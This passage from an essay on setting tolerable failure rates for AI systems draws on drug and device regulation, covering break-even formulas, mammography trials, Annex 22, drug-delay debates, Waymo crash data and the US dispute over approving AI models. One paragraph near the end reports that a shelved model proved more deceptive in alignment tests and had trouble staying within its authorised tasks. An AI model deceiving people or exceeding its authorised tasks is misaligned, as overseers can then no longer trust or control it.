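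Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The margin was 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be up to 1.2 times the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed. Readers with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with no increase in false alarms, and spent less time reading scans.

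A margin of 20% on top of 1.76 gives a limit of about 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women. This is a tolerable failure rate for one use of AI, set in advance and tested on more than 100,000 people. It means accepting up to one additional interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened to save radiologists' time. That might be a good exchange in a country with long waits for scans, because the time saved could go to women who would otherwise wait. It would be harder to justify if the hospital employed fewer radiologists instead.

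The conclusion also depended on the choice of margin. With a margin of 15%, the same results would have failed, because the data could not rule out an increase of 18%. A researcher who saw the results first could have chosen a margin to reach either conclusion.

### The break-even rate

If the alternative to an AI system is to have no help at all, the tolerable failure rate follows from two values. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct answer, *h* the harm from a wrong one and *p* the share of answers that are wrong. The system breaks even when total benefit equals total harm:

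(1 − *p*) × *b* = *p* × *h*, which gives *p* = *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If a correct answer brings 1 unit of benefit and an error causes 99 units of harm, the limit is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. At that limit, 1,000 answers include 990 correct ones, which bring 990 units of benefit, and ten wrong ones, which cause 990 units of harm. *h* is the average harm over all errors, including those that users catch in time, so the limit depends heavily on how many they catch.

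The AA-Omniscience results show how the formula works with real error rates. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is one wrong answer in six, or about 17% of the answers given. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 21% of its answers wrong on those unusually hard questions, so it would do more harm than good. Claude Fable 5.2, at about 13%, would pass, but this only means that using it is better than using nothing. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score under that weighting, so a user who could choose between them should pick it over Fable.

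Most AI systems replace something, such as a human service that also makes mistakes. One more error then costs *b* + *h*, because the user suffers the harm and also loses the benefit of a correct answer. If the AI has other advantages, such as speed, an assessor can express their value as a number of avoided errors:

tolerable failure rate = comparator's failure rate + (value of other advantages per case ÷ cost of one more error)

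Suppose human advisers get 20 cases in 1,000 wrong, and faster access is worth as much to users as avoiding five errors per 1,000. The AI may then make up to 20 + 5 = 25 errors per 1,000. If the AI is slower than the humans or gives more false alarms, the second term is negative, so it has to make fewer errors than they do.

### An email, chest pain and insulin

The table applies this formula to three uses to show how much the limit varies between them. All the values are invented.

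| | Drafting a work email | Chest-pain advice | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Writing it yourself | A nurse phone line | The dose calculator patients already use |
| Failure | A serious mistake in the email sent | Telling someone with an emergency to stay at home | A dangerous overdose |
| Comparator's failure rate | 2 in 100 emails | 5 in 100 emergencies | 1 in 100,000 doses |
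| Net value of other advantages, in avoided failures | 10 in 100 | 0.4 in 100 | 0.2 in 100,000 |
| Tolerable failure rate | 12% | 5.4% | 0.0012% |

The email draft saves five minutes and a serious mistake takes 50 minutes to fix, so the time saved makes up for one serious mistake in every ten emails. The limit drops quickly if the email matters more. When a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to fix, as it might in a message about a contract, the same five minutes make up for only one mistake in 200 emails, and the limit is 2.5%.

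For chest pain, an immediate answer is worth one missed emergency in 100, as in the imaginary survey. But the chatbot sends 180 people without an emergency to hospital, while the nurses send 150. If 50 needless trips are as bad as one missed emergency, the extra 30 trips count as 0.6 of a missed emergency, which reduces the chatbot's advantage from 1 to 0.4. The chatbot misses 4% of emergencies, so it passes. If respondents had accepted only ten needless trips to avoid one missed emergency, the 30 trips would count as three misses, the limit would fall to 3%, and the chatbot would fail.

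The comparator has an even larger effect. If the chatbot's users would otherwise have relied on their own judgement, the limit starts at the share of emergencies in which they would have stayed at home, which could be 2% or 20%.

For insulin, the alternative can't be no treatment, because people with type 1 diabetes die without insulin. The new software controls blood sugar a little better than the old calculator, but a dangerous overdose is so much worse than slightly high blood sugar that this advantage hardly raises the limit. The limit is 1.2 dangerous overdoses per 100,000 doses, 10,000 times lower than for the email. A patient who takes four doses a day takes 1,460 a year, so at that rate about one user in 57 would have a dangerous overdose each year. People who would accept the figure per dose might well reject the figure per year, so an assessor should show them both before asking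 what they would tolerate. Proving that a product meets such a low limit would take a very large amount of testing.

Assessors would rarely know any of these values precisely, so they should calculate the limit for a range of them. If the email assistant makes serious mistakes in 1% of drafts, it passes under almost any reasonable assumptions, and nobody needs to argue about exactly how bad a mistake is. The chest-pain chatbot passes under some plausible values and fails under others, so a survey of users would be worth its cost.

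### A no-decrease rule for medicine factories

European drug regulators have drafted a rule of this kind for AI used in drug manufacturing rather than in patient care. The draft, *Annex 22* from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), would add a chapter on AI to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S is an international body of medicine inspectorates, and it consulted on the text with the European Commission in 2025. The draft covers AI models in tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability, such as deciding whether to accept or reject a product.

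Clause 4.3 of the draft, titled "No decrease", requires a model's acceptance criteria to be "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces", so the manufacturer has to know how well the old process performs. An expert in the process has to define the criteria and have them approved before testing starts, just as researchers have to fix a non-inferiority margin before a trial.

In the formula, the tolerable failure rate equals the comparator's, with no allowance for other advantages. If human inspectors miss 20 cracked vials in every 1,000, software that misses 25 is unacceptable, however fast and cheap it is. This strictness makes sense in a factory because the manufacturer gains from faster inspection, while the patient who receives the cracked vial gains little or nothing.

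No finite test can prove that a model is exactly as good as the inspectors. A model with the same true performance would score below them in about half of all tests by chance. A manufacturer therefore needs either a small margin or a model that is clearly better than the inspectors. The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", but it doesn't set a margin.

The rule also does not cover chatbots, because the draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical tasks, along with any other model that may give different outputs for the same input. A manufacturer therefore could not use a language model to classify defects even if it made half as many mistakes as the staff. The exclusion depends only on the type of model, whereas a benefit-risk assessment would consider how often the model fails and how serious each failure is.

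That part may change, since responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in the summer of 2026 on the safeguards they would need. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The EMA had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, gave early 2027 as the planned publication date.

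### Whose values count

People with obesity disagreed about how much risk a weight-loss device was worth, so any single limit would be too strict for some of them and too lax for others. Device regulators can partly avoid this problem because a cautious patient can refuse an approved implant. Regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said they would be willing to approve a product if a study showed that a subgroup of patients would tolerate its risks. *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment* lists comparing patients' risk tolerance with regulators' as another use of preference data, which can show where the two differ.

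A user of a chest-pain chatbot can refuse it too, if the company publishes its miss rate. But many AI systems make decisions about people who never chose them. Suppose an insurer uses software to decide claims. Each correct decision saves the insurer $20 in staff time, and each wrongful refusal costs a patient $2,000. The break-even formula gives a limit of about 1%. At that rate, the insurer gains about $20,000 on every 1,000 claims, and ten patients lose a total of $20,000. These amounts cancel out in the formula because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them.

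When the benefits and harms fall on different people, assessors should also repeat the calculation using only the benefits and harms to the people at risk. The patients in this example gain nothing from the insurer's savings, so for them the tolerable rate is no higher than the error rate of the staff who previously handled claims. If the insurer passed on some of the savings as lower premiums or faster payments, patients might reasonably accept a slightly higher rate.

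The choice of values also lets developers cheat. A company that already knows its chatbot misses 4% of emergencies can look for a weighting that makes 4% acceptable. The remedy used for non-inferiority margins would also work here. The company, or preferably someone else, should publish the values before the test results are known.

### Errors of unequal severity

A single failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose two medical assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. A correct answer provides 1 unit of benefit, a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe error does 500. The first assistant makes 20 minor errors, so it provides 980 units of benefit and does 20 units of harm. The second makes 15 minor errors and five severe ones, so it provides the same benefit but does 2,515 units of harm, and its users would be better off without it.

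In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of medical AI that takes the severity of errors into account. It uses 100 real cases in which general doctors wrote to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Following an AI system's recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out something the patient needed. Checking only whether an answer's statements are true would miss most of these errors, because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a test that would have found a cancer.

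The researchers gave severe errors more weight than mild ones in the overall score. This is better than a plain count, but a developer could still offset a few more severe errors by removing many trivial ones. Where errors can kill, it is safer to limit both the number of severe errors and the weighted total.

### Averages that hide badly served groups

Natalizumab's average rate of PML was far below the limit of 12 per 1,000 implied by the patients' weighting. But for patients with all three risk factors, the rate was about 11 per 1,000 in their third and fourth years of treatment. If the drug slowed disability in those patients as much as it did in the trial, that benefit alone barely outweighed the risk.

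Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in the MASAI trial, readers using AI found 80.5% of cancers overall but only 71.1% among women with extremely dense breasts. Without AI, readers found only 60% of these women's cancers, so the women gained more from the software than average. A regulator that required at least 75% in every group would have rejected the system for the group that needed it most. Comparing each group's results with AI to its results without AI avoids this mistake.

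An average can also hide a group for which the system hardly works. The Pharmaceutical Online article describes a drug company its author advised, which used an AI tool to classify problems in its factories by risk. Staff approved each classification, and each seemed reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and rated problems as low or medium risk when those words were missing, including some that should have been rated high.

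Annex 22 would help to prevent this, because manufacturers following it divide the expected inputs into subgroups, such as sites or types of defect, and include enough test data for each. But testers can only check the subgroups they think of. Users of a public chatbot differ in language, age, education, illness and much else, and there are too many combinations to test them all. An assessor has to decide which differences could plausibly change the error rate or how much harm an error does, and test those first.

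### A poor comparator can excuse a poor system

With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99, a service breaks even at ten errors in 1,000. Under those values, the human advisers who made 20 errors in 1,000 would do more harm than good. Yet an AI system judged by comparison with these advisers would be allowed 25 errors in 1,000, even though it would also do more harm than good.

Comparing an AI system with doing nothing can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary doctor who did nothing in every case, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI system did better, including the one with a rate of 24.6%. The researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 general doctors, who did better with AI help than with conventional resources. Many AI systems scored higher on their own than doctors with AI help. A weak system could therefore improve care for a patient who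 otherwise has none, but worsen it for a patient whose doctor already uses a good system.

Existing practice may also be bad for reasons that are easy to fix. Before it adopted AI, Penda added simple reminders for common conditions to its medical records system. According to Korom and colleagues, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other improvements made at the same time also helped. If another clinic were still at 40%, an AI tool that raised the figure to 60% would easily beat existing practice, but the clinic would do better to install the reminders.

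Repeated comparisons can also lower standards over time. If each new product may fail up to 20% more often than the last, and regulators always use the latest product as the comparator, the failure rate could reach about two and a half times the original after five replacements. Products that pass are seldom that close to the limit, so the failure rate would probably rise more slowly. Regulators can prevent this rise by keeping the original service, or the best product available, as the comparator.

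The comparator should usually be the best alternative realistically available, which may be no service at all. In a town with no doctor and no prospect of one, a mediocre chatbot may be better than nothing, and refusing it because a London hospital does better would not help anyone there. The approval should cover only places like that town, and the regulator should set the limit again when a clinic opens or a better chatbot comes out.

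## Approving too easily and refusing too often

After assessors set a tolerable failure rate, regulators must still judge whether a particular product meets it. Because the evidence is never complete, they sometimes approve a product that does more harm than good compared with the alternative, or refuse one that does more good than harm. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, which takes the distinction from the economist Charles Manski, calls these type I and type II errors, but "wrongful approval" and "wrongful refusal" are easier to remember. A needless delay is a temporary wrongful refusal, during which patients who need the drug go without it.

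With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. More testing can reduce both, but it keeps good products off the market during the tests.

### Why regulators fear one mistake more

Doctors can often identify the people injured by a wrongly approved drug, but when a drug is wrongly refused, patients die of a disease they already had and their families never learn that the drug would have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places these patients in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that their invisibility gives the FDA a reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, similarly complained that Congress had held countless hearings criticising approvals, but that he couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug (reported in Seidman, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1977).

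Refusals become visible when patients know what they are missing. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of the agency. One found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient groups and heavy media coverage, most clearly for AIDS. The FDA also approved a drug for muscular dystrophy in 2016 and one for Alzheimer's disease in 2021 against the advice of its own committees. Most of the 15 studies measured how quickly the agency decided rather than how well, so they can't establish whether it wrongly approves drugs more often than it wrongly refuses them.

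Counting withdrawn drugs doesn't show whether a regulator approves too easily. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes an argument by the political scientists Carpenter and Ting that a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the regulator made a mistake, because the approval process may have had no way to detect the harm. Natalizumab's one-year trials, for example, could hardly have revealed an infection that first appeared after two years of use.

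### The dispute over drug delay

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs also worked, and it removed the limit on the FDA's time to object.

The economist Peltzman (1973) argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the 1962 change in drug law had harmed patients more than it helped them. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients per year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the change, predicting the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year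 for the later period, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have prescribed a new drug less once they had some experience with it. But demand was about the same four years after launch as it was shortly after launch, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. By his estimates, as Seidman summarises them, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because there were fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

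The weak point is the assumption that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. Many patients get better anyway, so a useless drug can keep a good reputation for years, which is largely why researchers run controlled trials. The article also left out safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. There he cautiously concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance.

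At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier decline, and he later objected that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. The officials also said that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was almost circular, because the agency counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence would justify approving it. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that part of the loss was drugs that nobody had developed.

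The pharmacologist William Wardell compared drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, and concluded that Britain had gained from getting effective drugs sooner and had suffered little additional harm. The FDA took his findings seriously. It had approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff traced this to one official who had the power to block them and distrusted whatever drug companies told him. The agency changed its procedures. In 1974, Wardell told Congress that the delays had shrunk, and a senior FDA official retracted the agency's earlier statements on the subject.

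Practolol, one of the drugs in the dispute, later became evidence for the other side. It was a heart drug sold in Britain that suited some patients with asthma better than the similar drug available in the United States. Doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution had spared patients a harm that nobody at the FDA knew about. This doesn't refute Wardell, whose conclusion was about the balance across many drugs, but it is a reason to distrust arguments from a single example on either side.

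### Calculating the best false-approval rate

Regulators could instead estimate the harm from each kind of mistake and choose the standard that minimises the total. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used Bayesian decision analysis to do this for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

By convention, researchers design a drug trial so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. This false-approval rate measures how often a regulator would mistakenly approve a drug that has no effect, not the share of patients harmed or the share of approved drugs that are useless. The same limit applies to drugs for a fatal cancer and for a mild skin condition, although the consequences of a mistake are very different.

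An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the inputs:

- **Chance that the drug works:** 50% before the trial.
- **Cost of a wrongful approval:** 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). This comes from national data on the harm done by medical treatment.
- **Cost of a wrongful refusal:** the severity of the disease on the same scale, calculated from deaths and disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
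- **Cost of testing:** trial participants may receive a useless drug with side effects, and each additional participant delays a working drug for everyone with the disease.

The calculation then finds the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. The trial's score is the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by its standard error. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a working one scores *d*, which increases with the size of the trial. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, the best pass mark is:

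pass mark = *d* ÷ 2 − ln(*R*) ÷ *d*

Here *R* is the harm from a wrongful refusal divided by the harm from a wrongful approval. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pass mark is halfway between the two average scores. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is about 10. With the recommended 1,027 patients in each group, *d* is about 2.8 and the pass mark is about 0.6. A useless drug would reach that mark 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7, *d* is about 4.3, and the pass mark is 2.25, which is stricter than the conventional 1.96.

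| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

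These are the 2015 figures. The 2019 article gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this method, the conventional standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, if the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also questionably sets the harm of a wrongful refusal equal to the full severity of the disease, as if a working drug removed the whole burden. Many cancer drugs only extend life by a few months. If a working drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would give a rate of roughly 4%, close to the conventional rate.

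The rate for breast cancer is low because its severity score is an average over nearly four million American patients, most of whom were not close to death. Breast cancer that has spread would have a much higher score, so a drug for it would face a laxer standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that they had no data on subtypes.

Regulators have become more open to this kind of trial. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance would sometimes allow designs that ignore the conventional rate, if the agency agrees and the company justifies the design in other ways.

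### The same calculation for an AI system

An AI system is good enough if it fails no more often than the tolerable failure rate. The false-approval rate is the chance that a system that isn't good enough passes the test. A regulator has to choose both rates.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a regulator is considering the chest-pain chatbot for two places and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad for patients in each. A remote town has no medical phone line, so a good chatbot would save 30 lives a year there and a bad one would cause ten deaths a year. A city already has an excellent nurse phone line, so a good chatbot would save only three lives a year there, and a bad one would cause 30 deaths a year by drawing callers away from the nurses. The regulator can use a strict test, which 2.5% of bad chatbots and 70% of good ones pass, or a lenient test, which 15% of bad ones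 and 95% of good ones pass.

| Expected lives lost per year through mistakes | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Remote town | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| City with a nurse phone line | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In the town, the strict test would lose 0.5 × 30% × 30 = 4.5 lives to wrongful refusals and 0.5 × 2.5% × 10 ≈ 0.1 to wrongful approvals. The lenient test is better there, although the strict test is better for the same software in the city. The reasoning resembles the break-even formula, but it weighs the regulator's mistakes instead of the chatbot's.

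Most of the data needed to apply this method to AI doesn't exist yet. Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up the severity of a disease in a national study, but no comparable study measures the severity of bad legal advice or a faulty benefits decision. To estimate the chance that a new system will help people, an assessor would also need a record of how often systems that passed similar tests turned out to help.

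The harm from a wrongful approval depends on how many people use the system before someone notices the problem, and on whether the developer can undo the release. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Releasing a system provisionally to a limited number of users would reduce this harm.

The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on what is already available. If a new model is only slightly better than the one people are using, they lose little from a three-month delay. They lose far more if the model can do something valuable that no existing product can.

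### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the AI system with the best evidence on both mistakes, partly because injuries are fairly easy to count and human drivers are an obvious comparison. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing the cars on American roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled road deaths under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the short term under nearly all of those assumptions, and in the long term under all of them. In some cases the difference was more than half a million lives.

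The comparison assumes that a car is 10% safer, which a regulator would have to establish from limited evidence. The permissive policy would also be hard to defend in public. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If every car drove itself and was 10% safer, about 4,000 of those people would survive without knowing that the policy had saved them. About 36,000 would still die, and newspapers could blame software for many of those deaths.

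When Kalra and Groves wrote, no company had a large driverless service. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
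| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it must report such crashes to the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can check. The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most.

Waymo raised its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

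The result applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and the benchmark excludes freeways. The data are also too sparse to compare deaths alone. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths on average over the distance Waymo has driven. The comparator is also debatable, because the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

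Still, the evidence is strong that keeping these cars off these streets would have been a mistake. Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles, 55 of them serious. The number of crashes avoided would be lower if some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. Waymo has now passed the 75% bar for injury crashes and the 90% bar for serious ones, but it gathered this evidence by carrying passengers. A regulator who required the same record before allowing the service would have had to wait for data that only a large service could produce.

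### The American dispute over approving AI models

In spring 2026, the US government considered requiring approval for the most advanced AI models. The immediate concern was cybersecurity, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious weaknesses in software. On 6 May, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an order under which such models would be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

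The comparison was inaccurate because drug approval weighs benefits as well as risks, and a test that measures only how well a model can hack would leave out the benefits.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that the order told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities, but made testing before release voluntary. The order also stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying that it could have made American companies less competitive.

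The idea still had support in October 2026, when Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI.

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that it gives companies an incentive to produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most influence over a company before its product goes on sale. Large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a company that can't sell its product without evidence will produce it. The institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, credits the FDA with much of what people know about how drugs work, because companies had to do the research.

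AI Now does not endorse a new agency, however. It thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, since a regulator can test whether a product works for a particular purpose. It doubts that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying models in advance. It also wants developers to prove that their products provide benefits, which most AI policy has neglected.

Critics reply that approval would repeat the drug delays on a larger scale. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in response to Hassett, notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type caused thousands of deaths each year. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a drug, and a delay would hold up all of them,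 from reading scans to finding security flaws. The article adds that large companies can afford the paperwork while start-ups can't, and that requiring permission for software that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

The argument about delay is the strongest of these, but it is weaker than the article suggests. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays in use, but most of a drug's development time goes to laboratory work and trials, not to waiting for the FDA to decide. Losing access to a new model also does less harm when the previous one remains available. Still, even a six-month approval process would take up about half the useful life of a model that lasts a year, so a regulator would need to work much faster than the FDA usually does.

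Both sides could accept that approval makes more sense for some products than others. A program that doses insulin has one main use, a known comparator and severe errors, so a strict test before sale would have relatively small drawbacks and prevent a lot of harm. A model that writes emails, code and poems has benefits and harms that no single test could measure. Carpenter and Ezell examine this difficulty in their analysis of FDA-style regulation for AI.

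### Who should set the rate

When no regulator can veto a release, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

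A developer can refuse to release its own product, at some cost to itself, even when no law requires it to. But it may change its standard when a competitor releases something better. Its incentives also differ from a regulator's. Few people notice when the FDA wrongly refuses a drug, but a company that shelves a good model knows it has lost sales. If the company releases a bad model, some of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. A regulator is therefore likely to be too strict, and a developer is likely to be too lax unless lawsuits or damage to its reputation would cost it enough.

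The people who would bear the mistakes have a better claim to decide how much each kind matters. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed that an advisory board of patients, possibly joined by doctors, companies and others, estimate the harm from wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, with the FDA making the final decision. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes how to use the same kind of calculation to set the standard of evidence for device trials based on patients' preferences. Patients with a serious, fast-moving disease might accept weaker evidence in return for a shorter trial, while those with a good existing treatment might prefer to wait.

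An AI regulator would have to choose the members of such a board carefully. AI Now distinguishes between the organisations that use an AI system and the people they use it on. If the system were software that decides insurance claims, a board of insurers would see wrongly refusing to approve it as lost savings, while a board of patients would worry more about wrongly approving it. The patients should have the greater say, since they would be the ones to go without treatment.

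## Indications: permission for a use, not for a product

The lenient test suited the chest-pain chatbot in the remote town, and the strict one suited the same software in the city. Drug regulators face this situation constantly, so they approve each use, or indication, separately. A company that wants to sell its drug for a second use has to apply again, with evidence for that use.

### The parts of an indication

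An indication names a medical condition, a group of patients and the terms of use. Natalizumab has two indications in the United States. One is for treating adults with relapsing forms of MS, without other MS drugs. The other is for treating adults with moderately to severely active Crohn's disease when the usual treatments have not worked or have caused harm. A patient with mild Crohn's disease falls outside both, even though the drug might help.

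European regulators approved natalizumab for MS in 2006 but refused it for Crohn's disease in 2007. The drug carried a risk of the same brain infection in both diseases, but the regulators were not convinced that it helped Crohn's patients enough to justify that risk. The FDA disagreed and approved it for Crohn's in 2008, with restrictions.

By the patients' weighting, natalizumab's benefit in MS justifies up to 12 cases of PML per 1,000 patients. If the drug prevented only five outcomes as bad as a progression in disability per 1,000 patients in some other disease, instead of 120, the limit would be 0.5 cases per 1,000. The 2006 estimate of one case per 1,000 is well below the limit for MS but would be twice the limit for the other disease.

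Regulators can also withdraw one indication and leave the rest. In 2011, the FDA revoked the approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, because further trials had not shown that it helped those patients live longer. The drug remained on sale for several other cancers.

### Intended use and context of use

Two similar terms appear in the rules for medical AI, and they decide different things.

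| Term | Applies to | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | A drug | The disease, the patients and the conditions of use |
| Intended use | A device | The purpose for which the maker offers it |
| Context of use | An AI model that produces evidence about a drug | The model's role in answering one question |

Intended use determines whether a product is a medical device. A wristband that counts heartbeats for joggers generally isn't one, but a similar wristband sold to detect an irregular heart rhythm is. Device makers also write "indications for use", which name the disease and patients the device is for, much as a drug's label does.

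A developer can therefore keep a chatbot outside device law by stating that it is not for medical use, regardless of what people ask it. But Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the real intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care, so the FDA should regulate it as a device.

The term "context of use" comes from the FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which defines it as the "specific role and scope" of a model in answering a question. The company then judges the risk of relying on the model by combining how much the model influences the decision with how serious a wrong decision would be.

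For example, a company might use a model to decide which volunteers in a drug trial can go home after a dose. The model's influence is high if its output alone determines who goes home, and lower if a nurse also examines every volunteer, although sending the wrong person home would be just as dangerous. A riskier context calls for stricter performance criteria and more documentation. Meeting these requirements makes the model's output usable as evidence but doesn't give anyone permission to sell the model. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

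### The FDA's two-axis grid

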